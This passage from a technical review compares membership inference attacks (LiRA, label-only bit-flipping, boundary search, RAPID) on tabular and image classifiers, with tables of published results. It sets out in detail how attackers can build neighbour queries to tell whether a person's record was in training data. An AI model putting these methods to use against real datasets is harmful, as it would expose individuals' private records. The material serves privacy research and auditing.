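Twenty independent yes/no columns with even odds are enough to produce about a million equally likely records. Real purchase records are not spread so evenly. Most shoppers buy only a few of the 600 products, and some of the shortest shopping lists probably recur. A table with hundreds of columns could still be coarse if nearly everyone had one of a few common rows, and the share of unique rows varies widely among real tables.

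Average risk can also be low while some people are highly exposed. Suppose 99% of people share 1,000 equally common records and the other 1% each have a unique record. The worst-case advantage rises only from 0.125 to about 0.135, but an attacker facing the leakiest method could identify every member with a unique record, with no false alarms.

Aubinais and colleagues suggest making data coarser. They sorted the handwritten digits of MNIST into 20, 50 or 100 clusters and trained a network on each coarser version of the data. With 10,000 training images, Δ could be at most 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 respectively, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 97.1%, 97.7% and 98.4%. These accuracies are surprisingly high because clusters of handwritten digits usually mix some 4s with 9s, so a network that sees only the cluster should confuse them. The paper does not explain how the networks were scored.

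Experiments on images support the idea that even inexact copies protect a record. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, added slightly shifted or distorted copies of chosen CIFAR-10 photographs to the training data. For the most vulnerable photographs, the attack's score fell from 0.55 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding ordinary photographs of the same class lowered it by only 0.03.

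Copies can also make a non-member look like a member. Liu and colleagues tested LiRA on news articles, setting its threshold for a 1% false positive rate with shadow models trained on neither the article being tested nor anything like it. The attack flagged as members 99.7% of articles that were absent from the training data but had near-copies in it. An insurer could likewise wrongly conclude that a woman's record was in the training data because it contained another patient's record with matching details.

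### What a simpler model of a binary table leaks

The worst case for 2^600 possible records assumes a method that reveals its training rows, but many models retain much less information about them. The simplest summary of the purchase table is a list of 600 frequencies, one for each product.

Murakonda, Shokri and Theodorakopoulos (2019), in *Quantifying the Privacy Risks of Learning High-Dimensional Graphical Models*, calculated the strongest possible attack on such summaries and on richer models called Bayesian networks, in which the probability of buying one product can depend on whether the shopper bought certain others. The attack's scores for members and non-members follow two bell curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is approximately

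√( number of parameters / number of training records )

For 600 frequencies computed from 3,000 shoppers, the distance is 0.45, which corresponds to an AUC of 62%. The attack reached only 57%, partly because purchases of different products are related, so the 600 frequencies carry less separate information than the formula assumes. Letting each product's probability depend on up to three others gave the model 3,431 parameters and raised the measured AUC to 75%. On the location table, the same change raised the AUC from 59% to 70%.

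The number of possible rows does not appear in this formula. A model trained on a table with 2^600 possible rows can therefore leak little if it has few parameters per training record. With 10,000 shoppers instead of 3,000, the frequencies alone would in theory give an AUC of about 57%.

Publishing only how often each product is bought exposes some shoppers more than others. Azize and Basu showed in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) that a person's exposure depends on how far her record lies from the average, relative to the usual variation in each column. If the columns are independent, a product bought by a share p of shoppers adds (1 − p)/p to a buyer's exposure and p/(1 − p) to a non-buyer's, before the total is divided by the number of records, n. A product that 1% of shoppers buy adds 99 for a buyer and about 0.01 for everyone else. A few rare purchases can therefore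 add more to a shopper's exposure than hundreds of common ones.

### Examples per class

Sharing a label with many other people also offers some protection, even if no two records are identical. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied image classifiers that start from a network pre-trained on a large general collection and learn a new task from a smaller, private one. They first analyzed a simplified version that stores only the average of each class and scores a record by its inner product with that average. For this classifier LiRA is the best possible attack, and its advantage at a fixed FPR falls roughly as

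TPR − FPR ∝ 1 / √S

where S is the number of training examples in each class. Four times as many examples halve the advantage.

A made-up purchase example shows where the square root comes from. The inner product of two yes/no rows is the number of products that both shoppers bought, so a shopper's score is the average number of products she shares with the training shoppers in her class. Suppose she bought 40 products and shares 12 with a typical shopper in a class of 100. If she is a member, one of the 100 is herself, and she shares all 40 products with herself, which raises the average by 28/100 = 0.28. If the number of shared products has a standard deviation of 4, the average also varies by chance between training sets, by about 4/√100 = 0.4. Her presence shifts the score by 0.7 of these standard deviations. In a class of 400, her presence adds 0.07 and the chance variation is 0.2, so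 the shift is 0.35 standard deviations. When the shift is small, the attack's advantage shrinks in proportion to it.

The discrete-data bound follows the same pattern. When all records are equally common, C_K(P)/√n is almost exactly one divided by the square root of the average number of copies of each record. In the discrete case, a person is hidden among people with an identical row, rather than among everyone with the same label.

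Some of the assumptions behind the class-size law fit tabular data. The analysis assumes that records in a class follow a bell curve, which rows of zeros and ones cannot do. The score still comes close to a bell curve because it is an average over many shoppers. This argument is weaker for the location table, which has about 40 training records per class, and for the smallest purchase classes, which have fewer than 30.

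The simplified model also assumes that class averages are perpendicular to each other, but groups of shoppers overlap because nearly everyone buys some of the same products. It assumes independent records too, but one patient may have several stays in the hospital table. The law is least reassuring for a shopper whose purchases nobody else in her class made. If the model was trained without her, her score is always 0, so any higher score reveals that she was in the training data, however many other shoppers are in the class.

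The biggest difference is that Tobaben and colleagues mostly trained only the last layer of a network, whereas the usual purchase and hospital networks learn every parameter from private records. They warn that the law may not hold for large networks trained from scratch. A formula they fitted to their own results predicted less leakage than Carlini and colleagues had measured on such networks, although Carlini's team also used a stronger version of LiRA that queries altered copies of each image.

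If the law did apply to Purchase-100, increasing the training set from 10,000 records to the 98,700 used in the LiRA tests would cut the advantage to about a third. In the simplified model, the number of classes has no effect of its own, although more classes tended to mean more leakage in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments.

On real images, the advantage fell at about the predicted rate for most records but more slowly for the most vulnerable one. Tobaben and colleagues studied individual images from a two-class set of tissue scans. At three high quantiles of vulnerability, the advantage fell as S to the power −0.56, −0.57 and −0.48, close to the predicted −0.5. For the single most vulnerable image, the power was −0.27, so halving the advantage would take about 13 times as much data.

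They also estimated how much data would reduce leakage to the level allowed by differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect a model. For a fairly strict guarantee (ε = 1) and an FPR of 0.1%, protecting the average record would take about 19,000 examples per class. At an FPR of 10%, it would take only 160, but protecting the most vulnerable record would take about 7 million.

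### How close real training comes

Attack experiments give a lower limit on Δ for a trained model, and the discrete-data theorem gives an upper limit. For the coarse hospital table with 1,000 possible records, Δ must lie between 0 and 0.125. For a table with hundreds of varied columns, it could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, because the theorem covers every training method, including one that publishes its training data. Aubinais and colleagues leave the analysis of particular methods, such as gradient descent for neural networks, to future work.

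Computing Δ directly for a real network is impractical because it requires comparing probability distributions over all the network's parameters. In *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2025) found a substitute that takes less computation for models with parameters rounded to save memory. It uses only the differences in loss between possible rounded versions of the model. On artificial data, it ranked rounding methods in nearly the same order as a direct estimate. It indicates which method is safer but does not measure how much a given model leaks.

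Theory suggests that accurate models will memorize some rare records. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) analyzes data in which many kinds of record are so rare that each appears about once in a training set. When the labels are hard to learn from other examples, a method that does not fit these one-off records loses accuracy on later records of the same kinds. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) describes problems in which an accurate model must even store details irrelevant to its task. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that for a standard family of simplified learning problems, any data-efficient method with error below a certain level must leave a constant fraction of its training records identifiable from its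 output. These results point to more memorization on the hospital table, where a patient's procedure can differ from what the rest of her row would suggest, than on the purchase table, where the products determine the label.

Attacks may also fall short because the attacker knows too little about the population. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, by Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), studies averages of n training records released with random noise. An attacker who knows the population exactly can succeed once the data has roughly n + n²ρ² columns, where ρ is the size of the noise in standard deviations of the data. They proved that an attacker who has to learn about the population from samples may need about that many samples too. For 10,000 training records and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million, while shadow-model attacks use roughly as many records as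 the target trained on and gain little from more. Privacy tests that rely on these attacks may therefore underestimate leakage. However, the proof covers normally distributed data and noisy averages, and without noise the requirement drops to about n samples, which existing attacks already use.

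## Testing a record's neighbours: image changes and flipped bits

Some attackers query the target model with altered copies of a record as well as the record itself, because training on a record often changes how the model responds to similar inputs too. This suits photographs well. A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after someone mirrors it or shifts it by two pixels, so developers routinely train on altered copies of each example, a practice called data augmentation. If the photograph was in the training set, the model probably trained on mirrored and shifted copies as well, and the attacker can query those too.

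Any change to a purchase record makes it describe a different shopper, so the record has no equivalent of a mirrored photograph. Researchers therefore often query the model many times per photograph but only once per record, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from the attack.

### What extra image queries add

Carlini and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on photographs that were sometimes mirrored and shifted by up to four pixels in each direction. That gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 possible versions of each photograph. LiRA, which compares the target's confidence with that of shadow models, caught more members when it used some of these versions:

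| Queries per photograph | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (with its mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 (with shifts) | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 (all versions) | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The mirror image alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, extra queries raised the true-positive rate from 24.1% to 27.6%. They did not improve an attack that applied a single loss threshold to all photographs, probably because the mirror image of an easy photograph is also easy, whether or not the photograph was in the training set.

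In their 2026 replication, Jebreel and Sánchez also used 18 queries per photograph: the original, eight copies shifted by two pixels, and the mirror images of all nine. They used one query per purchase record. Carlini's team also used one query per record for the purchase and Texas tables, because it had trained those models without augmentation.

Researchers disagree about why the copies help. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gain to training, which lowers the model's loss on the copies as well as the original. In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), He, Yang and colleagues think that averaging over several copies cancels some of the randomness in how a given model scores a given input. They found that four queries gave most of the benefit. If averaging is the main cause, slightly altered purchase rows might help as well.

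The evidence suggests that training on shifted copies of images makes membership easier to infer by querying those copies. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) trained small CIFAR-10 models with and without shifted copies. Training with five-pixel shifts raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the generalization gap. It weakened an attack based on the model's confidence in the original photographs, but strengthened an attack that queried the shifted copies. The second attack became stronger even than the confidence attack had been on the model trained without shifts.

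A test with random noise also suggests that querying altered copies helps mainly when the model was trained on such copies. In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) added slight noise to the photographs they queried, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 17.9%, against 17.8% for ordinary LiRA. This is weaker evidence, because noise that slight may hardly change the model's output, in which case averaging would help little. If that conclusion is right, altered purchase rows will add little unless the developer also trained on altered rows.

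### Changes too small for a table

Other attacks use changes that were not used in training. *Merlin*, from *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), repeatedly adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a record and counts how often the loss rises. Training pushes the loss on members towards a minimum, so a small step in any direction should tend to raise it. Merlin reached a precision of nearly 93%, while the earlier attacks in the comparison stayed under 74%. But when Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100 queries per photograph, it identified 0.0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

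The Merlin experiments included Purchase-100X, an expanded version of the purchase table. Merlin's noise might turn a 1 into 1.007 and a 0 into −0.012. A neural network can process such values, but no real purchase record contains them, and a service that accepts only yes/no entries would reject the query. Noise of about 0.01 per column over 600 columns moves the record a straight-line distance of about 0.01 × √600 = 0.24. Adding one product moves it by 1, so the smallest change that still describes a possible shopper is about four times as large as the noise.

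Wen and colleagues computed which changes to a photograph would be most revealing. Their *Canary* attack adjusts the photograph's pixels to make shadow models trained with the original and shadow models trained without it disagree as much as possible about the altered version. The attacker finds these adjustments using gradients, which measure how a slight change in each pixel would affect each model's output, and then runs LiRA on several photographs altered this way. With ten queries per photograph, Canary raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 17.8% to 22.0% on CIFAR-10, from 53.9% to 56.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.0% to 5.2% on MNIST.

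Wen and colleagues let each CIFAR-10 pixel value change by at most 2, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each image has 3,072 values to adjust, and the attacker had only 64 shadow models to fit them to, so without a limit the search found images that separated the shadow models perfectly but did not work on any other model. The same proportional change to a purchase record would shift an entry from 0 to less than 0.01, and rounding to whole numbers would restore the original record.

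Canary chooses its queries by gradient search, which cannot be applied directly to discrete data. Wen and colleagues therefore expected text and tables to be difficult, and He and colleagues left Canary out of their tests on the location and Texas tables. An attacker could choose queries without gradients. She could try all 600 single-product changes to a purchase record on her shadow models, or all 179,700 pairs of changes, and keep the ones that best separate models trained with the record from models trained without it. She could still overfit, because the best of 179,700 candidates on a few dozen models may have scored well by chance.

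It is not clear that attacks on tabular records lose much by going without Canary. He et al. compared offline Canary with offline LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, Canary identified fewer members on three of the four image datasets (for instance, 1.7% against 2.2% on CIFAR-10), and it took nearly three times as long. LiRA used 128 shadow models and Canary used 64, which may explain part of the result.

### When the model returns only a label

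Neighbours matter more when a service hides its confidence scores. With only one label for the record, an attacker can do little more than check whether the model classifies it correctly, which is Yeom and colleagues' test. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the *gap attack*, since its balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the generalization gap. *Sampling Attacks* (2020) showed that repeated queries can recover much of what the attacker loses when the scores are hidden, although researchers once thought that returning only labels would stop any stronger attack.

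An attacker can query the model with rotated or shifted copies of a photograph and record which ones it labels correctly. A small classifier, trained on a shadow model's answers, then uses this pattern to predict whether the photograph was in the training set. On CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 photographs, Choquette-Choo and colleagues beat the gap attack by 3 to 4 percentage points with the best settings. Rotations of up to eight degrees and shifts of one or two pixels worked. Smaller changes rarely altered the label, and larger ones caused mistakes on members and non-members alike.

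Another option is to measure how far a photograph lies from the decision boundary, the border where the model's predicted label changes. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, the distance is an exact substitute for the confidence:

distance = log( p / (1 − p) ) / ‖w‖

where p is the confidence in the predicted class and ‖w‖ is the length of the model's weight vector. The numerator is the same logit that LiRA uses. If ‖w‖ is 2, a confidence of 90% puts the record 1.1 from the boundary, and a confidence of 99.9% puts it 3.5 away. Neural networks do not follow the formula exactly, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold roughly.

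The attack uses an algorithm called HopSkipJump to estimate a photograph's distance from the model's decision boundary from labels alone. The algorithm starts from an input that the model assigns to a different class and moves along the boundary towards the photograph. With about 2,500 queries per photograph, at an estimated cost of about 25 cents, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 88.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used all the model's confidence scores.

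Where the search starts affects the measured distance to the decision boundary. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual search missed the nearest boundary point for more than half of the images. A version that first searched towards every other class found that point for almost all of them and identified more members at low false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

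This search suits a photograph because every pixel can take intermediate values, but nearly every point on the path between two purchase records would contain fractions of a purchase.

### Flipping bits at random

For yes/no features, Choquette-Choo and colleagues replaced the search with random flips. The attacker makes many copies of a record, flipping each entry between 0 and 1 with a small probability, and counts how often the model still gives the correct label. The more often it does, the farther the record probably lies from the decision boundary. The attacker tunes the flip probability on a shadow model.

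If a shopper bought 20 of the 600 products and each entry in a copy of the record is flipped with a probability of 1%, the copy gains an average of 580 × 0.01 = 5.8 products and loses 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The chance that a copy is identical to the original is 0.99^600, or about 0.24%. With a flip probability of 0.1%, 55% of copies would be unchanged and the model's prediction would seldom change. At 5%, the average copy would gain 29 products, more than the shopper bought.

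A simplified calculation shows how labels can replace confidences. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and each flip moves the logit by about 2, up or down at random. Six flips then typically move it by about 2 × √6 = 4.9. A shopper's record with a confidence of 99.9% (a logit of 6.9) keeps its label in about 92% of copies, and one with a confidence of 90% (a logit of 2.2) keeps its label in about 67%. A hundred queries are enough to tell these two records apart. Distinguishing records that keep their labels in 92% and 93% of copies would take thousands, because with 100 queries each estimate is typically off by almost 3 percentage points.

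Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 10,000 queries per record on the tables. Their results, in balanced accuracy, were:

| Dataset | Gap attack | Attack on all confidences | Label-only attack | Neighbours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% | random noise |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | random noise |
| Texas-100 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% | random noise |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% | random noise |
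| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% | boundary search |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% | boundary search |

For the three binary tables, the noise is bit flips. Adult also has numerical features, which need Gaussian noise. On Adult, the attack did no better than the gap attack.

Flipping bits recovered all of the confidence attack's advantage over the gap attack on the purchase table, but only about 6 of the 10 percentage points on the Texas table. The labels may explain the difference. A purchase class is a cluster of similar rows, so a shopper with a few extra products usually belongs in the same class, and a model that changes its answer is probably unsure. A patient with a few extra diagnoses might really need a different procedure, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of whether the model trained on her record.

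On purchase records, the flip attack also scored 1.3 points higher than the confidence attack. This is possible because 10,000 labels around a record can carry information that one list of confidences at the record does not, but the lead could also be an accident of tuning.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues report a training set of 1,600 rows for the location table, the same figure as in the 2016 paper. That figure does not fit the table's size, so their sets may have been smaller than stated or may have overlapped.

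Flipping bits does expose a weakness in MemGuard, a defence that alters a model's confidences to confuse attackers but never changes the predicted label. MemGuard cut the confidence attack to 50.0%, the same as guessing, on all four tables, but the label-only scores did not change. A developer who tested MemGuard only against confidence attacks would conclude that it worked.

Even so, label-only attacks do not reliably identify members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks caught nearly all members, so a balanced accuracy of 87.4% on purchases implies that the flip attack also flagged about a quarter of non-members. If 1% of candidates were members, only about 4% of the flagged shoppers would be members. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes its own label-only attack, notes that earlier ones typically need many queries and have difficulty reaching a high TPR at a low FPR.

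The models were also badly overfitted. A gap attack score of 67.1% implies a generalization gap of about 34 percentage points. Jebreel and Sánchez's purchase network, trained on nearly ten times as many records, had a gap of under 5 points.

### Shoppers who could not exist

Random flips create odd neighbours. In the example, they add 29 products for every one they remove, because the shopper's record has far more zeros than ones. Every product the shopper hasn't bought is equally likely to be added, whether it is milk or something rarely bought. The average copy has 25.6 products instead of 20, and few real shoppers may have a similar combination.

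Flipping bits works less well on the location and hospital tables. A location row has one set of columns for map squares and another for venue types, so a flip can add a visit to an Indian restaurant without adding any square that contains one. With a 1% flip probability, about 62 of the 6,170 columns in a hospital row would change. If each age and hospital has its own column, as is usual in this format, the altered copy could describe a patient who is both 34 and 71 and stayed in three hospitals at once.

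Rows whose flipped bits describe impossible people may still separate members from non-members, as the scores show. But the model was trained on nothing like them, so its outputs depend partly on how it happens to handle such inputs. A shifted photograph avoids this problem because it still looks like something the model was built to classify.

An attacker could make more realistic neighbours by redrawing entries instead of flipping them. She would pick each entry with some probability, then mark that product as bought with probability equal to the share of all shoppers who buy it. Shokri and colleagues drew whole rows this way to make data for shadow models. If the average shopper also buys 20 products and the attacker redraws 15% of the entries, the copy loses at most 3 products on average and gains the same number, mostly popular ones, so its total stays at about 20.

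Redrawing each column separately would still break the links between products that people buy together, such as nappies and baby food. To keep more of these links, the attacker could copy a block of entries from the record of a real shopper in the same class. An attacker with enough data to train shadow models already has such records.

Hospital records also need a step that redraws a whole attribute at once, such as a patient's age or hospital, instead of single columns. The anonymous columns of the original Texas table prevent this, but the named attributes of Texas-100X would allow it.

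He et al. used no extra queries on text, which has no natural augmentation, but they point to a 2023 attack on language models by Mattern et al. that compares a text with artificially generated variants of it. Realistic generated rows would serve the same purpose for tables. They would probably be better neighbours than flipped rows, but the model would not have trained on them, so they could not fully do what mirrored photographs do for images.

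### How much of the gap comes from the attack

At an FPR of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues' LiRA attack caught 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 with 18 queries per photograph and 4.1% on the purchase table with one query per row, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. With one query per photograph, it caught 5.6% on CIFAR-10, which narrows the gap to 1.5 points. As a rough estimate, the extra queries account for about two thirds of the original gap.

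The replication by Jebreel and Sánchez found a larger gap, with a TPR of 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 4.5% on purchases for their baseline models. They do not give a one-query figure for CIFAR-10. If extra queries multiplied the TPR by 1.5, as they did for Carlini's team, the one-query TPR would be about 6.9%, and the gap would shrink from 5.8 points to about 2.4. This is only a guess, because the two teams used different networks.

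LiRA identified 33.2% of members in the hospital table with a single query, compared with 27.6% on CIFAR-100 with many. Without the extra image queries, the hospital table's lead grows from 5.6 points to 9.1. The attack therefore does not explain why the hospital models leaked more, and if anything it hid part of the difference.

Even with one query each, the comparison is not quite fair, because only the image models were trained with augmentation. Carlini and colleagues found that models trained with stronger augmentation were harder to attack because they overfit less. A single-query attack might exceed 5.6% on a CIFAR-10 model trained without augmentation, which would make the purchase table look relatively safer again.

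The attacks are mostly biased towards understating the risk for tables compared with photographs. Researchers have had years to refine their queries about photographs, and the 18 versions of each photograph they commonly query match what the models trained on. The usual LiRA tests on tables query only the record itself and none of its neighbours, so a low score on a table is weaker evidence of safety than the same score on photographs.

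## The same attacks on tables and on images

Four research teams have each run one attack on both tables of yes/no values and small images. They disagree about which kind of data leaks more, partly because they trained on different numbers of records, used different networks and measured success differently. An attack score means little without the training size and the model's accuracy on new records, and neither team that ran LiRA on the hospital table reported that accuracy.

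### Nine tasks in 2016

Shokri and colleagues gave nine tasks to Google's machine-learning service, which trained a model for each without revealing its type. They attacked every model with the shadow-model classifier, at a prior of 50%. For comparison, the last column below gives the precision of the gap attack, which flags every record that the model classifies correctly. This precision is calculated from the two accuracies.

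| Task | Training records | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10,000 | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Location | 1,200 | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% | 59.8% |
| Texas | 10,000 | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 56.4% |
| Purchase-2 | 10,000 | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
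| Purchase-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Purchase-20 | 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Purchase-50 | 10,000 | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| Purchase-100 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 60.3% |

On the tasks with few classes, the attack barely beat the baseline, so the model's confidences gave it almost no information beyond whether the model's answer was right. With 50 or 100 purchase classes, the attack beat the baseline by a wide margin.

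The five purchase tasks use the same 600 columns and the same number of training records, so they are the 2016 paper's best evidence on how the number of classes affects the attack. Shokri and colleagues reasoned that a model with more classes has to retain more about its training records to tell the classes apart. It also returns a longer confidence vector, which gives the attacker more information. With two classes, either confidence determines the other, because they add up to 1.

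As the number of classes rose, the average number of training records per class fell from 5,000 to 100, and test accuracy fell from 98.4% to 65.9%. Google's service may also have chosen different types of model for different tasks, which could explain why precision jumped from 59% to 86% between 20 and 50 classes while the yardstick rose by only 3 points. The service did not reveal which types it chose.

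For the photographs, the team trained its own small convolutional networks, a standard design for images. On CIFAR-10, the attack's median precision across the ten classes was 78% with 2,500 training images, and it fell to 74%, 72% and 71% with 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. On CIFAR-100, it was 100% with 4,600 and with 10,520 images, 98% with 19,920 and 97% with 29,540. Even with the largest training sets, the networks correctly classified only 60% of new CIFAR-10 images and 20% of new CIFAR-100 images.

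The image results help separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of class size. The attack had a median precision of 78% against a CIFAR-10 network with 250 images per class, and 98% against a CIFAR-100 network with about 200 per class. Class size cannot explain much of that difference, but overfitting might, since the CIFAR-100 networks did so much worse on new images.

Purchase-100 and CIFAR-100 can be compared more closely, because both have 100 classes and the team tested both with about 100 training examples per class. The attack's median precision was 94% on Google's purchase model and 100% on the CIFAR-100 network. When the team trained its own networks on the tables, with 10,000 records each, the attack's overall precision was 87% on purchases (test accuracy 66%) and 77% on hospital stays (test accuracy 55%). The attack was therefore most precise on the photographs,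 but the network trained on them misclassified four out of five new photographs.

Training the networks differently on the same data changed these scores substantially. Shokri and colleagues retrained their purchase network with a penalty on large weights, which raised its test accuracy from 66% to 72% and lowered the attack's balanced accuracy from 92% to 77%. The same penalty on the hospital network raised test accuracy by one point, to 56%, and lowered the attack's balanced accuracy from 83% to 66%.

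### LiRA puts the tables on either side of the images

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. The table shows the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% by the online attack and by the offline attack, which takes less compute.

| Dataset | Training records | Test accuracy | Online LiRA | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 92% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
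| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 60% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| Texas | about 33,700 | not reported | 33.2% | 24.6% |
| Purchase-100 | about 98,700 | not reported | 4.1% | 1.4% |

The paper does not state the training sizes for the two tables or describe the networks. The sizes given here are based on the assumption that the team trained on half of each table, as it did with the images.

The hospital model leaked about eight times as much as the purchase model, and the two image models fell between them. Class size explains only part of this. Tobaben and colleagues' rule, that an attack's advantage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, gives a rough correction. CIFAR-100 had 250 training images per class, the hospital table about 337 records and the purchase table about 987. LiRA scored 24.1% on CIFAR-100 with a single query per image, the same number it used per table row. From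 that score, the rule predicts about 21% for the hospital table and 12% for purchases, but the measured scores were 33.2% and 4.1%.

The rule comes from a different kind of model, so these predictions are rough. Still, one table leaked more than predicted and the other less. Both consist of yes/no features, so something other than feature type must explain the difference.

The labels are a likely cause, and an experiment with images supports this. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each added image, they measured the gap in confidence between shadow models trained with it and those trained without it. Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs mostly scored close to zero. Correctly labelled photographs from another dataset scored somewhat higher, and CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels scored much higher. A hospital stay with an unexpected procedure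 resembles a photograph with the wrong label.

Each part of the attack had much the same effect on tables as on photographs. On the hospital table, separate loss thresholds for each record identified 14.9% of members. Switching to the logit scale lowered that to 8.4%, and then adding the Gaussian curves raised it to 33.2%. The purchase table followed the same pattern (2.7%, 0.2% and 4.1%), as did CIFAR-100 with one query (7.4%, 2.8% and 24.1%). The exception was CIFAR-10, where the logit scale alone helped slightly.

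The offline attack kept about 85% of the online attack's score on CIFAR-10, 81% on CIFAR-100 and 74% on the hospital table, but only 34% on the purchase table. The paper does not explain why. A possible reason is that the purchase model is already confident about many shoppers it has not trained on, so high confidence alone does little to distinguish members. A test that uses only offline LiRA will make purchase models look safer than they are.

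### Two scores for the hospital table

He and colleagues also ran LiRA on the hospital table, and it caught 4.3% of members instead of 33.2%. On the location table it caught 9.0%. Their results for tables and images are:

| Dataset | Training records | Test accuracy | Offline LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Offline LiRA, AUC | RAPID, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 835 | not reported | 9.0% | 83.9% | 16.4% |
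| Texas | 11,222 | not reported | 4.3% | 68.1% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 82.4% | 2.2% | 53.4% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 48.5% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 18.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 80.0% | 3.6% | 54.7% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | 16,548 | 94.7% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.9% |

CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with more pictures of the same ten kinds of object, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The target models were two-layer fully connected networks for the tables and VGG16, a larger image network, for the photographs.

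RAPID is He and colleagues' own attack. Comparing a record's loss with shadow models' loss on it usually helps an attack, but it can make a non-member with a high loss look like a member, even though a high loss is good evidence that the model never trained on the record. RAPID therefore trains a small network on both the raw loss and the loss adjusted by this comparison. It beat offline LiRA on all six datasets using only four reference models and one shadow model, so an attacker could do much better than LiRA's scores in this table.

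Some of the difference between the two hospital scores comes from the version of LiRA used. Carlini and colleagues' 33.2% is for the online attack, and their offline attack scored 24.6%. The version does not explain the remaining drop from 24.6% to 4.3%, because both of those scores are for offline attacks on the same table, each presumably with 128 shadow models.

The size of the training set does not explain the drop. He and colleagues trained on about a third as many hospital stays, and models trained on less data usually leak more. Their network was also clearly overfitted, because a plain loss threshold reached an AUC of 77.6% against it, higher than LiRA's 68.1%.

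The attacker's data are a more likely reason. Carlini et al. drew each shadow model's training set from the whole table, so the shadow models shared many records with the target. He et al. split the table into three equal, non-overlapping parts for the target, the shadow models and the reference models. They think shared records help the attacker by making the shadow models more like the target.

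In a separate test, RAPID's reference models shared data with the target, and their number rose from 4 to 64. RAPID's scores on the four image datasets at least doubled, for example from 5.1% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10. The extra models may have contributed, although the team had found diminishing gains beyond two.

Carlini and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sharing. They trained target and shadow models on 50,000 images each from CINIC-10, once with possible overlap and once without, and LiRA did equally well both times. But CINIC-10 has 270,000 images, so an attacker has plenty of fresh ones. A third of the hospital table is only about 22,400 stays. Both findings could be right if LiRA needs a large and varied supply of data more than it needs overlap.

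He et al. do not say whether each of their 128 LiRA shadow models had its own random sample of records. Their four RAPID reference models shared one sample and differed only in their random starting values. If the LiRA models also shared one sample, their outputs would have been too similar. LiRA would then have underestimated how much a non-member's confidence can vary, and wrongly flagged more non-members as members.

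The change of set-up lowered scores on every kind of data, including images. Offline LiRA scored 7.1% on CIFAR-10 in Carlini's tests and 2.2% in He's, a fall of about two thirds. Its score fell by about half on CIFAR-100, from 22.3% to 11.5%, and by more than four fifths on the hospital table. The larger fall on the hospital table may come from the network, which Carlini's team did not describe, but the papers do not give enough detail to settle this.

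The location score is also less certain than it looks. With only 835 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows no false positives, so if a single non-member had scored higher, the attack could have caught far fewer members than the roughly 75 it did.

### A better-trained purchase model

Jebreel and Sánchez trained much more accurate models than the 2016 team did. They used 256 shadow models, treated each in turn as the target, and averaged the results. They trained the models for each dataset in two or three ways.

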